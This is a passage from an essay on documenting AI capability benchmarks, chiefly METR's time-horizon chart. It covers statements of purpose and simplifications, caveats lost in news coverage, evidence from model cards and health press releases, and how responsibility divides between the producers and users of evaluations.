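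Some simplifications are easier to show than to describe. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside any time horizon. The first shows how difficulty changes with human time, which makes the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes easy to see. The second shows each system's predicted success at every task length, not just the length at which it reaches 50%. A manager could look up one-hour tasks on the second plot but would still need the warning about messy work.

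### Do engineering tools need a theory?

Many engineers see benchmarks as simple, standard tools for quick improvement and tolerate some doubt about what they measure. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but argue that an engineer who relies on a score still assumes that some differences matter and others are noise, and that writing these assumptions down needn't slow anyone's work. It also prevents misunderstandings when other people use the results.

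One example is a program that screens 1,000 people for a disease that ten of them have. A program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time but finds none of the ten. A second program finds eight of them but also raises 40 false alarms, so it is right only 95.8% of the time. An engineer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the first, even though it detects no cases. Accuracy is a simple and standard measure, but it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a strange assumption for a screening programme.

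This example supports asking for less than Jo and Wilson do. The engineer needs to know that the program's purpose is to find sick people, and how harmful each kind of mistake is, but doesn't need a theory of what it means to be capable of diagnosis. For a test used only within the engineering team, one sentence is probably enough, such as "We use this to catch faults overnight, and nobody should quote it outside the team." The fuller card becomes worthwhile when somebody wants to make a claim about an ability or publish the score.

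The effort of writing a statement of purpose and simplifications is a weak reason to leave it out of a public evaluation. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a system on its task suite, including checking for cheating and repairing broken tasks. A 150-word statement, reused for every system, adds very little to that. Collecting the evidence for the statement can take a lot of work, but an evaluator who hasn't measured the direction of a bias can say so in a few words.

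### Is prediction enough?

Others care less about what a score means than about whether it predicts real outcomes, such as accidents, failures at work or user satisfaction. An employer with good records of which tasks AI agents finish without help may not need a theory of capability to decide what to delegate. Jo and Wilson agree that real outcomes are the final test. They argue only that an explicit account of capability makes it clearer what a score predicts.

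There is a strong case for judging a model by its predictions when the outcomes exist and conditions stay the same. But regulators of dangerous abilities usually have no outcomes to check, and conditions change whenever a developer releases a new system. A benchmark may also have predicted last year's failures only because two errors happened to cancel out.

Researchers also learn more from a failed prediction when its assumptions are written down. For example, Naam found a gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the one OpenAI observed in its own work. The main cause could be messier work, a stricter idea of success, a fitted curve that is unreliable at 80%, or the conversion from another index, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. Each has a different remedy. With a list of assumptions, researchers could change one at a time, for instance by having people judge METR's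 tasks the way OpenAI's staff judge their own.

### Will readers drop the caveats?

The most serious objection is that careful statements lose their caveats once they reach the public. Kwa told *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026 that, because of hype, people would drop the caveats whatever METR did. Plenty of evidence supports this. For example, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's researchers never claimed that their findings applied to tasks in general. People on social media did claim this, and in the posts Marcus saw, nobody considered that software might be a special case.

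News stories also leave out details. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly introduces METR's chart as a measure of software development, but then reports that AI is getting "twice as good" about every seven months. Doubling the horizon is a much smaller change than that suggests. With the slope used in an earlier example, it raises a system's success rate on 4-hour tasks from 50% to 67%. Newsroom America, summarising another outlet's story, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of six or seven, possibly because it confused the chart's overall trend with a faster recent one.

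Some readers do use the caveats. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson then spoke to METR employees, read their explanations and wrote an article correcting several misunderstandings, which he probably could not have written without the documentation. Cotra quoted a 12-hour horizon and explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. But neither is a typical reader, because Cotra works at METR and Thompson went looking for the limits.

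Journalists seem more likely to repeat a caveat when it is part of a report's main message. Kinniment and colleagues put one in the title of METR's November update, which says that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". They also tested the limits of the older task suite by giving systems work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's headline then reported that AI's gains "lag on judgment", and Coast FM's headline also covered the difficulty of measurement. Two headlines are limited evidence, but they suggest that journalists are less likely to leave out a measured weakness than a warning in a footnote.

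Research on health news supports the same conclusion. Adams and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to different wordings. About 20% of news stories included an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect when the release had one, compared with almost none when it didn't. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 60% of cases when the release's headline and main claim did, compared with 32% otherwise. Press offices didn't always use the wording they were assigned, and comparing the groups as randomised gives much smaller differences (15% against 10% for the statement, and 56% against 52% for headlines). The larger differences may therefore partly reflect which releases carried the careful wording. Still, most stories omitted the statement even when the release included it, so it seems wiser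 to make the main claim accurate than to rely on a caveat to correct it.

METR could state the uncertainty and the field in the same phrase as the number. "4 hours 49 minutes" looks precise to the minute, and a journalist who copies it unintentionally leaves out the uncertainty. "About five hours of software work, possibly as few as two or as many as twenty" is harder to misuse. METR already does something similar by printing its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart, so the warning is included when someone shares the whole chart.

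### Do these documents change how people use results?

There is little direct evidence that these documents help readers make better decisions. Bordes and colleagues showed that their factsheet can describe three very different benchmarks, but they did not test whether it improves readers' decisions. Jo and Wilson did not test this for their card, nor did Bean and colleagues for their checklist.

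The closest evidence concerns model cards, the documents that developers publish with AI systems to describe their uses and limits. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI systems. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and were much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular systems with little or no documentation, and downloads then rose moderately. This suggests that people notice documentation, but it doesn't show that they used the systems more appropriately. If a card attracts users without changing what they do, it could even make misuse more common.

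The finding about limitations is a reason to be careful with optional questions in templates. Bordes and colleagues give priority to what another researcher would need to repeat an evaluation, and leave fuller coverage optional. This makes a factsheet quicker to complete and suits researchers, but a buyer would probably find a list of unsuitable uses more useful than the exact output settings.

Researchers could test whether a short statement of purpose and simplifications helps buyers choose a system. They could give buyers the same test results with or without the statement, ask them to choose a system for a described job, and count the poor choices. If the statement cut poor choices from 40% to 30%, they would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also compare a list of limitations with a statement that connects each limitation to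 a claim, since the case for the second format currently rests on reasoning alone.

### Who is responsible for what

Producers and users each know things the other doesn't. METR knows how it timed people and which task times it had to estimate, while a manager knows how much harm a mistake would do and how messy the company's work is. As Wallis's challenge brought out, a producer can't be expected to foresee every use, but users can only check what the producer recorded.

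The bank regulators' 2011 guidance sensibly divides the work when a bank buys a model from another company. The seller should supply test results, explain the model's design and intended use, and point out where using it may cause problems, but the bank still has to validate its own use. For AI evaluations, the producer would likewise publish the purpose, the simplifications and the direction in which each skews the results, and the results for each type of task. Whoever proposes a new use would then show that the results support it, as the American testing standards already require. Jo and Wilson call for clearer norms about reusing scores, and this division of work would be a reasonable first one.

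Producers should accept more responsibility for uses that they encourage or can easily foresee. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa 2025), points out that many developers have promised to base safeguards on measures of specific capabilities. It calls benchmarks that accurately track and forecast capabilities a foundation for responsible AI governance. A policymaker could easily read this as encouragement to write time horizons into safety rules. Kwa's later note defends using time horizons more narrowly, mainly for their long-run slope.

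By then the chart had a large political audience. Nguyen and Fithian report that it helped to inspire campaigns to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The slope is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software tasks. Anyone who claims that a particular horizon is dangerous needs separate evidence, and METR can reasonably be expected to tell them so, since it now knows that such people read its work.

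A report can also disclose some simplifications more openly than others. Transformer, a harsh critic of the chart, credits METR's researchers with being open about their unrealistic tasks, but complains that they were less open about having timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from their peers. Producers may not notice simplifications that seem natural to them. An outside reviewer is more likely to catch these if they draft the list of simplifications, or at least read it before publication.

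Statements also go out of date. The change log on METR's page lists a corrected error in March 2026 and the warning about 16 hours in May, so anyone who copied a horizon in February has neither the correction nor the warning. Users should record the version and date of a result, and check for corrections before an important decision. METR also tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems, because it skips some releases. In August 2026, for example, the page had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A journalist using the chart to decide which company is ahead could rank a company too low because METR skipped one of its models.
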